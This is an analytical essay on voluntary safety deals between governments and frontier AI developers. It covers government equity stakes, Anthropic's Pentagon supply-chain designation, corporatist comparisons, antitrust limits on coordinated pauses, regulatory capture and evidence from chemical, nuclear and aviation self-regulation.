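OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic has kept its distance from the talks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50 per cent, which could bring a large say in how the company is run as well as a much larger share of the gains.

The case for public ownership is reasonable, since the public bears much of the risk from frontier models and might deserve part of the profit. But the government would also be regulating a company in which it had a financial interest. Suppose officials were deciding whether to delay an OpenAI model, and the delay would reduce the company's value by 2 per cent, or about $17 billion. The government would lose about $850 million on a 5 per cent stake and about $8.5 billion on a 50 per cent stake.

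The government already has a financial interest in these companies through corporate income tax, which takes 21 per cent of taxable profits. Once a company makes steady profits, that interest is worth more than a 5 per cent stake. But the tax applies to every developer, so it gives officials no financial reason to prefer one over another. If the government held shares only in OpenAI, it would gain when customers left Anthropic for OpenAI. An order like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 would then look suspicious even if officials had good safety reasons for it.

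The government could reduce the conflict by giving up its votes or by putting the shares in a fund that regulators do not control. When it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Such terms limit political interference in the company, but the government still gains from a high share price. Holding equal percentages of all the leading developers would address favouritism between them, but the government would still profit from lenient rules for the whole industry.

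OpenAI would benefit from giving the government 5 per cent of its shares even if it asked for nothing specific in return. It would gain a powerful co-owner with a financial interest in its success, and the government could not easily threaten the company without putting its own investment at risk.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created the powers to make such designations mainly to keep sabotaged or otherwise untrustworthy technology out of government systems.

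The courts have since reached conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

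The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander would understandably not want to depend on software that its maker might change during an operation. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful weapons the military uses. But the Pentagon could have acted on both concerns by buying from another supplier. Most developers can alter their models through updates, so the majority's reasoning might also apply to many of Anthropic's competitors.

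A company that refuses a customer's terms normally loses only that customer's business. The designation made refusal more damaging by officially labelling Anthropic a risk, which could also worry other customers. If the California ruling holds, the Constitution gives a developer some protection against punishment for what it says, but that protection does not include a right to sell to the military on its own terms.

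Anthropic continued to deal with the rest of the government despite the dispute. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company. Officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's cooperation on safety, even as the Pentagon treated it as a risk.

Anthropic would have had a stronger position if the other developers had also refused. The Pentagon had three more suppliers under contract and could do without Claude, but it would have struggled to replace all four at once. However, the developers had no association to organise a joint refusal, and refusing together might have broken competition law. Anthropic still had its commercial customers, but a developer that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

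## Whether the AI deals are corporatist, and how long they can last

In nearly all the AI deals, each developer signs for itself rather than through an association. Anthropic, for example, had no association to back it when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The European bargains mostly ran through associations, though these varied a lot in how well they controlled their members.

| Case | Who is represented and bound | Privileged standing | What each side gives | Counterweight | What follows a breach |
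|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1938–1991 | LO and SAF, with strong control over members | Seats on agency boards | Industrial peace for freedom from labour laws | Unions and employers balanced each other | Discipline by LO or SAF, and a risk of legislation |
| Britain, 1974–1979 | TUC, with weak control over unions | Regular talks with ministers | Wage restraint for new labour laws and tax cuts | None, as employers were outside the deal | Sanctions on firms, until Parliament rejected them |
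| European carmakers, 1998–2008 | ACEA as a group, with no target for each firm | Closed talks with the Commission | Lower emissions for a delayed law | None at the table | No penalty, but a law followed |
| German accident insurers, from 1885 | Every industrial firm, by compulsion | Power to write safety rules | Accident pensions for protection from lawsuits | Workers, with half the seats only from 1951 | Fines |
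| French asbestos committee, 1982–1995 | Manufacturers and most unions, but it bound nobody | Main adviser to ministries | Expert advice for continued sales | Unions, which also feared for jobs | Nothing |
| White House pledges, 2023 | Sixteen companies, each for itself | Public role as partners in policy | Safety promises for standing | None | No set penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies, each for itself | A signatory reportedly wrote the first draft | Controls and audits for latitude they already had | None | No set penalty |
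| US pre-release testing | Individual developers | Private view of the testing framework | Access to models for expert feedback and official goodwill | None known | Possible export controls, on unpublished criteria |
| Seoul pledges and British testing | Twenty companies at Seoul, and individual developers with AISI | Commercial agreements with AISI's parent department | Access to models for free expert tests | None with any power | No set penalty |
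| EU code of practice | Signatories, though the AI Act binds other developers too | Separate workshops with the drafters | Expertise and detailed reports for simpler supervision | Civil society groups, with less access | Fines or withdrawal from the market under the Act |
| Proposed US trades | Large developers, mostly by statute | Varies by proposal | Tests or audits for relief from state laws or lawsuits | Civil society groups and state legislators, through Congress | Fines, or loss of legal protection |

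### A corporatist exchange without an association

The AI deals most resemble the European bargains in what the two sides exchange. Developers supply information that officials could not easily get otherwise, such as AISI's results for the Astra models. They also lend governments legitimacy, as the six companies did when they endorsed the official view on cryptography. In return, developers see rules early and deal directly with senior officials.

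However, governments have seldom made lighter regulation conditional on AI developers' cooperation, in the way the Commission did with the carmakers in 1998. Trump's accord and Britain's testing agreements show no sign of such a condition, and Anthropic's concessions in June 2026 only won back market access that the government had just taken away.

The bigger difference is in how the firms are organised. The developers score low on nearly every feature of Schmitter's definition. No single body represents them, no developer has to join one, and no organisation accepts state controls in exchange for recognition. LO and the German insurers made other people comply, which a developer does not do by keeping its own promise.

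The AI deals are therefore corporatist in what the parties exchange and mostly pluralist in how the firms are organised. Sweden's five decades of stability are a poor guide to how long the AI deals will last, because the Swedish bargain relied on two organisations that could discipline their members.

### Rival descriptions

State capitalism is one alternative description. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* defines the American version as the government acting as an activist investor, a deal broker and a "rentier" that charges firms for access to its market. In 2025, for example, the government invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earths company, and took a special share in US Steel. Chen's *The Big AI State* (2026) argues that the Trump administration is coordinating the AI market, not deregulating it. The administration does this by reducing the risks of building data centres,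 opening new markets and buying stakes in important suppliers.

Chen's argument describes the financial side of the deals well, and it would fit the developers' position even better if the government accepted shares in OpenAI. It is less useful for explaining the safety deals, because CAISI receives access to models but no dividends, and the conditions on Anthropic concerned security and reporting. But the argument suggests another source of leverage for officials. If developers value help with power and data centres more than they fear regulation, officials could threaten to withdraw that help.

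A less flattering description is that officials and individual firms are trading favours. Sandler warns that intervention in single firms is especially open to abuse, because the president and cabinet can decide one company's fate. The secret testing criteria and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic both fit this view. But officials asked OpenAI to restrict a model that June, apparently because its capabilities were similar, which suggests that they applied some common standard.

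The deals could also be early steps towards government control without public ownership. In that case officials would gradually add reporting duties, security rules, limits on customers and eventually licences. The June directive looks like such a step, but the rest of 2026 does not show a steady move in that direction. The testing order disclaimed any licensing power, and the September accord left the choice of auditors to the companies.

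The Chinese state controls technology companies much more tightly than the American government does. Wu reports in *Techno-Federalism* that scholars have long classed Chinese technology policy as state rather than societal corporatism, a distinction drawn from Schmitter. Companies must allow the Communist Party to set up cells, which in private firms supervise the board's decisions. By 2023 more than 92 per cent of large companies had a cell. In the United States, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and then challenge the Pentagon in court.

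Wu argues that AI is now nudging China towards societal corporatism, because the state increasingly depends on private developers. In July 2024 a Shenzhen court introduced a system that recommends orders to judges and is built on a local company's language model. Wu also cites a study of the internet court in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. The court upheld online shopping platforms' own rules and enforcement decisions in more than 98 per cent of e-commerce cases.

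These examples show that some Chinese firms have gained influence, but they are single firms, not the associations Schmitter had in mind, so Wu's account of China has the same gap as a corporatist account of the American deals. Wu also doubts that self-governance by American firms can last long without stronger legal guardrails, because it relies on industry leaders to restrain themselves.

### Why firms break a promise that benefits them all

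An example with invented numbers shows why self-restraint is fragile. Suppose six firms have promised safeguards that cost each of them 40. A law would cost each firm another 100, whether or not it had kept its promise. The chance that the law passes is 10 per cent if all six comply, and it rises by 10 percentage points for each firm that defects.

| Firms that defect | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a firm that complies | Expected cost to a firm that defects |
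|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50 | – |
| 1 | 20% | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 30% | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 50% | 90 | 50 |
| 5 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 70% | – | 70 |

Each firm expects legal costs of 10 if all six comply and 70 if all six defect. Universal compliance therefore saves each firm 60 in expected legal costs, which is more than the 40 it spends on safeguards.

But a firm that defects alone saves 40 and adds only 10 to its own expected legal costs, because the other five bear the rest of the added risk. Its net gain is 30 however many others have already defected, so all six defect and each ends up with an expected cost of 70 instead of 50. The European carmakers had a similar problem with their shared target.

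If the safeguards cost only 5, however, defecting would save a firm less than the 10 it added in legal risk, and every firm would keep its word without enforcement. Low compliance costs can keep a voluntary deal in place for years, which may be why no company walked away from the 2023 pledges. Those pledges required little that the leading companies were not already doing.

An association that could bind all six firms would solve the problem, because the firms would then choose between 50 and 70 together. Five members would be enough. If the sixth firm defected, the other five would each expect to pay 60, which is still better than 70. With only four members and two defectors, each member would expect to pay 70 and gain nothing from complying.

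A penalty that falls only on the defector also works if its expected size is more than 30. If officials noticed one breach in four, they would need a penalty above 120. The June directive was this kind of sanction because it applied to Anthropic but not its rivals. However, its unpublished criteria weakened the incentive to comply.

A law has a more complicated effect if it requires only the promised safeguards, so that a firm that already has them pays nothing more. Complying now costs 40 for certain, while a lone defector expects to lose only 20, so at least one firm will still defect. Once two firms have defected, a third would expect to lose 40, so it gains nothing by defecting too. Three or four of the six firms therefore keep the promise, where none did before. If the law were certain to pass, a defector would lose 100 and all six would comply. The EU code comes closest to this last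 case, because the AI Act already applies.

The model assumes firms choose once, but real firms face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the costs recur every year and the other five firms would respond to any defection by defecting permanently. A defector would then gain 30 once and lose 20 in every later year. Complying would be the better choice as long as firms weighted each year's costs at least 60 per cent as heavily as the previous year's. But the other firms would have to notice the defection, which is difficult when the safeguards are inside a company.

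The model also leaves out the race between developers. A firm that complies while its rivals do not may lose customers, and lose more of them as more rivals defect. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. However, OpenAI had put off its sale that year while it worked on safety.

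Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. An unsafe AI system can damage its own developer, and some executives may care about safety for its own sake. In the model, the six firms are identical and the law only hurts them, but a large developer might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more. One serious accident could also raise the chance of a law by more than several quiet defections would.

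### Whether developers can bind one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing the developers have to an association. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That March they all signed an agreement on voluntary information sharing. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

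The forum can choose whom to admit, and its *Membership* page lists as criteria proven ability to build or deploy frontier models, a safety record and a willingness to contribute. But a developer can train and sell models without being a member, as xAI did. Exclusion is therefore a much weaker sanction than it was for German factories, which had to belong to an insurer.

A stronger body may follow. In September 2026, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* described private talks among leading companies about a new safety organisation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. If it could discipline members, it would be a big step towards private interest government, but it would lack the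 public supervision that kept the German insurers honest.

Such a body would also have to comply with American antitrust (competition) law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for it. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

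Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing development after a model fails a safety test.

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers agree to stop if any of them has a model that fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, whose findings can stop them all | Substantial, though the developers would have a better defence |
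| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Joint testing and sharing of incident reports are much safer legally than an agreed pause. A 1993 statute requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review. New guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

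On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

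The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to what they call "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their case may be weak if it relies mainly on public statements, because they have to prove an agreement and courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as one. Even so, the threat of triple damages gives company lawyers a reason to discourage any joint commitment that would cost the companies much.

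Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety talks, while Altman said the work could begin without one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

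Suspicion of these agreements is reasonable, since a group of developers that can delay dangerous models could also delay useful ones or keep out a rival. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. According to one of them, the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and a Supreme Court precedent arguably prevents judges from counting safety as a benefit that outweighs harm to competition. If so, developers could not defend an agreed pause just by proving that it made people safer.

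Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing and technical standards. But the safest legal route to a costly pause is a government order, which would also mean the developers did not need to bind one another.

Even a lawful American association would leave out important developers, especially Chinese ones. If these firms offer similar models with fewer safeguards, the signatories may lose customers by keeping their promises. An accident with a Chinese open-weight model could also lead to a strict law for American firms that had kept all their promises. Zhipu's signature at Seoul shows that Chinese developers will sometimes join a general pledge, but no Western association could punish them for breaking it.

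### Whether governments can keep their side

An American president can promise restraint only on behalf of the executive branch. The president cannot stop Congress from legislating or a customer from suing, and a successor can reverse the policy, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Sandler argues that major changes in how the government treats firms last only when officials have clear legal authority, stable funding and expertise. The White House accord rests on signatures and a task force, so a new administration could drop it easily.

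The November 2026 midterms strengthened the threat of legislation. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI. But Trump can still veto a bill, so the elections have increased scrutiny of the companies more than they have raised the chance of a strict law before 2029.

A stronger threat of legislation does not always make firms keep their promises. Suppose the midterms raised the starting chance of a law in the earlier calculation from 10 to 40 per cent. If the law cost every firm 100 whether or not it complied, a defector would still save 40 and add only 10 to its expected costs, so all six would defect. If the law spared firms that complied, a lone defector would save 40 but expect to lose 50, so all six would comply.

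The content of the bills therefore matters as much as their chances of passing. A developer that already had good audits and incident reports would have less to change under the FRONTIER Act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would treat careful and careless developers much more alike. According to a November 2026 report in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

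The ban has little chance of becoming law under Trump, but it could still affect the bargaining. It might make compulsory audits look acceptable to developers, much as the European Parliament's demand for 90 g of CO2 per km helped the Commission bargain with carmakers. But if developers came to believe a ban was inevitable, they would have less reason to spend money on voluntary promises and more reason to finish their most advanced models before it took effect.

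The testing agreements are likely to last longer than the White House accord. CAISI's agreements survived a change of president and AISI's survived a change of prime minister, probably because both sides get something useful from them and give up little. The EU code should last longer still, because the Act supports it. The White House accord could also last for years if its standards stay easy to meet. It will be under much more strain the first time an auditor's finding requires a company to delay a valuable model while its competitors release theirs.

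## Capture and safety effects across the cases

A bargain can last for years without serving the public, as happened with the French asbestos committee. A durable AI deal is worth having only if it makes AI safer and does not let the companies set policy. Researchers have studied the companies' influence in some detail, but nobody has measured whether the AI deals prevent harm, so most of the evidence on safety comes from older industries.

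### Influence and capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. One of their examples is a weak federal policy that overrides state policies, which is a risk of the American pre-emption bills. Another is an agency with two mandates that achieves only one, a risk Britain runs by managing AI testing and AI investment from the same department.

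Showing capture therefore takes more than a record of meetings. An investigator would need the draft as it stood before the firms saw it, the firms' request, the changed text, and some sign that officials would not have made the change on their own. The investigator would also have to show that the change left the public worse off.

The best-documented change in the AI cases is the cut in the government's maximum testing time from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the June 2026 order. Industry very likely influenced the cut, but nobody has shown that testers need more than 30 days, so any harm to the public is unproven. The testing framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot even compare its drafts.

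### Two lists of mechanisms

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, most of them in the United States. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered for AI. Their final list has 15 mechanisms. Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence through academic research (10) and selective release of information (9).

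Some interviewees thought voluntary commitments were a form of agenda-setting, because they give legislators a ready-made idea of what a law should contain. The White House accord of 2026 fits this description, since its signatories suggested that a future law might codify the steps they had already agreed to.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. But none of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and the study took place before most of the AI deals. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether a policy served the public.

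Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a longer list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the final counts depend heavily on how those discussions went.

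The counts also depend on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the first three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second.

A more basic problem is that the list includes lobbying and private meetings as mechanisms of capture whether or not policy got worse. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, these are only forms of influence. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their data alone cannot support that conclusion. The list is more useful as a set of things to look for, including companies ignoring existing laws or interpreting them too generously, which the interview study left out.

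### What closed bargaining makes worse

Closed talks strengthen some of these mechanisms, while others would work just as well if every meeting were public.

| Mechanism | Effect of closed bargaining | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Worse | Developers met the EU code's chairs before there was a draft |
| Selective information | Worse | No outside expert can point out what a company has omitted |
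| Direct part in writing rules | Worse | A signatory reportedly drafted the White House accord |
| Influence over private regulators | Worse | Companies choose their own auditors under the accord |
| Personal ties and status | Worse | The same few executives and officials meet repeatedly |
| Political donations, advertising and media influence | Little changed | Companies can pay for these without any talks |
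| Funding of academic research | Little changed | Universities need money and computing power anyway |
| Jobs for former officials | Little changed | Companies want their contacts and knowledge either way |
| Disregard for existing law | Little changed | It depends mainly on enforcement |
| Flooding officials with comments | Probably better | It works best in an open consultation |

Opening the talks would therefore help with only part of the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, firms know more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions would remain even if the White House published its framework.

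Timing matters as well as openness. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the stage before officials write a proposal might be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. A public interest group that joins after the first draft misses that stage.

### Why some sympathy for firms can help

Excluding companies from the talks would also have drawbacks. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argued in *Tripartism* that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm cooperate (repeated dealings and officials with some discretion) also let the firm capture the regulator. The usual protections against capture, which are limiting discretion, rotating staff and making each agency cover several industries, also make cooperation harder.

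Their model is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the official can enforce them flexibly or harshly. Each side gains most by exploiting the other's goodwill, but both do better if they cooperate than if they fight. In the model, capture is a matter of degree, and the official gives a weight α to the firm's interests and 1 − α to the agency's.

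Suppose each side scores 4 for exploiting the other, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if they fight and 0 if it is exploited. The official's gain from treating a cooperative firm harshly is then (1 − α)(4 − 3) + α(0 − 3), or 1 − 4α. The gain from punishing a firm that evades the rules is (1 − α)(2 − 0) + α(2 − 4), or 2 − 4α. The official therefore gains from treating a cooperative firm harshly only if α is below 0.25, and from punishing an evasive one only if α is below 0.5. The table shows the outcomes if the firm moves first and can predict the official's response.

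| Weight on the firm's interests (α) | Response to good faith | Response to evasion | Firm's best choice | Score (firm, agency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Harsh | Punishes | Evade | 2, 2 |
| 0.4 | Flexible | Punishes | Comply | 3, 3 |
| 0.6 | Flexible | Lets it pass | Evade | 4, 0 |

An official with moderate sympathy for the firm gets the best result for the agency, because the firm can risk being honest but still expects punishment for cheating. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. Under the stricter definition used for AI policy, the case in the middle row would not count as capture, because the public gains.

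An official may drift from 0.4 to 0.6 without anyone noticing. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", in which a public interest group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same standing to take the firm to court. The group need not attend every meeting, because the possibility that it will attend also has an effect. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations could staff only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes so it could step in later.

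Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that their case was purely theoretical. A reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, objected that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals would probably not make regulation serve the public better. Reiss (2012) seems right to treat it as an empirical question when a close relationship between regulator and industry serves the public.

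### Who could fill the third seat

None of the European or AI bargains gave a public interest group all three of equal information, a seat and legal standing, so the cases test only parts of tripartism. The unions on the asbestos committee had a seat but also had jobs to protect, which suggests that the group needs independence as well as access. German industrial accidents became less serious before 1914 without a third party in the bargain, because the regulator could reject the insurers' premium scales. A strong regulator may therefore substitute for tripartism.

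The EU code comes closest among the AI deals, but civil society groups do not receive the full safety reports that companies send to the AI Office.

Several kinds of organisation could take the seat for AI, and each has a weakness:

- **AI safety groups** such as SaferAI can understand a technical report, but many of their staff could earn more at a developer. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of people critical of corporate influence, at an academic conference, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had.
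- **Consumer groups and unions** represent more of the people at risk, but few have specialists who could challenge a developer's test results.
- **Insurers** have money at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite cite insurance representatives who pushed for tough product standards to limit losses. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks has a similar interest in safer models, but little reason to press for protection against disasters that no policy covers.

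Whoever takes the seat will also need security clearance for some of the testing. The government would decide who gets it, so officials could quietly exclude a difficult critic.

The group could be captured too, or could exaggerate dangers to attract donations. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let rival groups compete for the seat. They mention two ways to choose the holder democratically. Political parties could name their preferred groups in their election platforms, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group and favour those that collected the most. The voucher idea came from Schmitter.

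For a body meant to act as a counterweight to the AI industry, a fixed term and public funding would probably matter most, because a body that the industry can abolish is a poor protection against capture. The US chemical industry once had a Public Advisory Panel. A former member writes in *Environmental Ethics* that he served on it for seven years and that it was later abolished, which he took as a sign of the industry's weak commitment.

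### Corporatism and pollution across countries

The most direct evidence that corporatism can produce good regulatory results comes from environmental policy. *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies* (Scruggs 1999) used regression analysis to compare countries' environmental results since the early 1970s and found that neo-corporatist countries did much better than pluralist ones. Whether a country had a consensual democracy, in which parties share power, explained much less.

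With seventeen countries, a regression with five explanatory variables would have eleven degrees of freedom, so one or two unusual countries could change the result. Scruggs addressed this in a later book by dropping influential cases, looking at Western Europe alone and trying other measures of performance. These were the right checks, but they cannot separate the effect of corporatism from everything else that countries like Sweden and Austria have in common. For example, voters who care about the environment might produce both strict rules and cooperative industries.

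Later research has also pointed to party politics. Jahn's *The Agenda Setting Power Model in Comparative Politics* studied 21 democracies from 1980 to 2012 and found that governments' positions on the environment and on the left–right scale had separate effects on environmental performance. It also found that actors with veto power could block governments with environmental aims. These findings offer another explanation for some of the differences between countries, though they do not refute Scruggs.

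Even if Scruggs is right about the cause, his finding only weakly supports the AI deals. The countries that did well had broad associations whose members both caused and suffered from pollution, and frontier developers have no comparable association.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a better comparison for the AI pledges. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, after the industry's reputation had fallen for a decade and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. When researchers examined the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

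King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its good name.

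Members did not improve faster than other firms after joining, and they seem to have improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year on the measure of relative emissions. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, although that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

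The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so an observer who looked only at members might have judged Responsible Care a great success.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. It used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that did not.

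The programme did better on accidents. The same two economists estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013) that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method gave a figure of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods found a reduction.

One plausible reason a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, voluntary AI deals may work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as theft of its models, and worst against harm to outsiders.

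Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that member chemical firms also received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. Such regulatory latitude is rarely measured. It may have been sensible if members had fewer accidents, so it is not clear evidence of capture.

Members may have benefited even where safety did not improve. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the chemical industry set up its programme, an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical firms. A safety pledge can therefore be worthwhile for an industry because it protects the industry's reputation.

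Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. This result is a reason for caution about the White House accord, which relies heavily on outside auditors. It does not prove that certification was useless, however, and certification may have helped with pollution.

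### Nuclear power and aviation

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and they list several advantages it had over Responsible Care. It covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also punish a plant that ignored the institute. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

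Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation. Their evidence comes from regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. They draw eight lessons and make seven recommendations, five for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators.

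These cases show that voluntary initiatives can help in dangerous industries. They are weaker evidence of how often such initiatives work, because Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where the initiatives had already played an important part. Nuclear plants and airlines also operate under licences that a regulator can withdraw. AI, like nuclear power, has only a few leading companies, but they compete hard, and no American agency has the authority over them that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear plants.

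### What would show that AI deals improve safety

The AI deals have so far produced mostly documents and tests. The most direct safety benefit is probably that AISI helps developers fix weaknesses. But no study has compared the harm that followed the deals with the harm that would have occurred without them.

The absence of a catastrophe would not prove that the deals had improved safety. If they cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82 to 90 per cent. Researchers will have to rely on more frequent events and on tests that companies cannot easily prepare for.

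| Subject | Could be only better paperwork | Would suggest a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Governments test more models | A finding delays or changes a release, and a second test confirms the repair |
| Safeguards | Safety reports get longer | Outside testers need more time and money to defeat each new model's safeguards |
| Audits | Auditors approve every company's controls | Auditors find flaws that testers planted without telling them |
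| Accidents | Companies report fewer incidents | Victims and outside investigators find fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use |
| Membership | Signatories publish more than others | Signatories have fewer serious failures than similar companies that did not sign |

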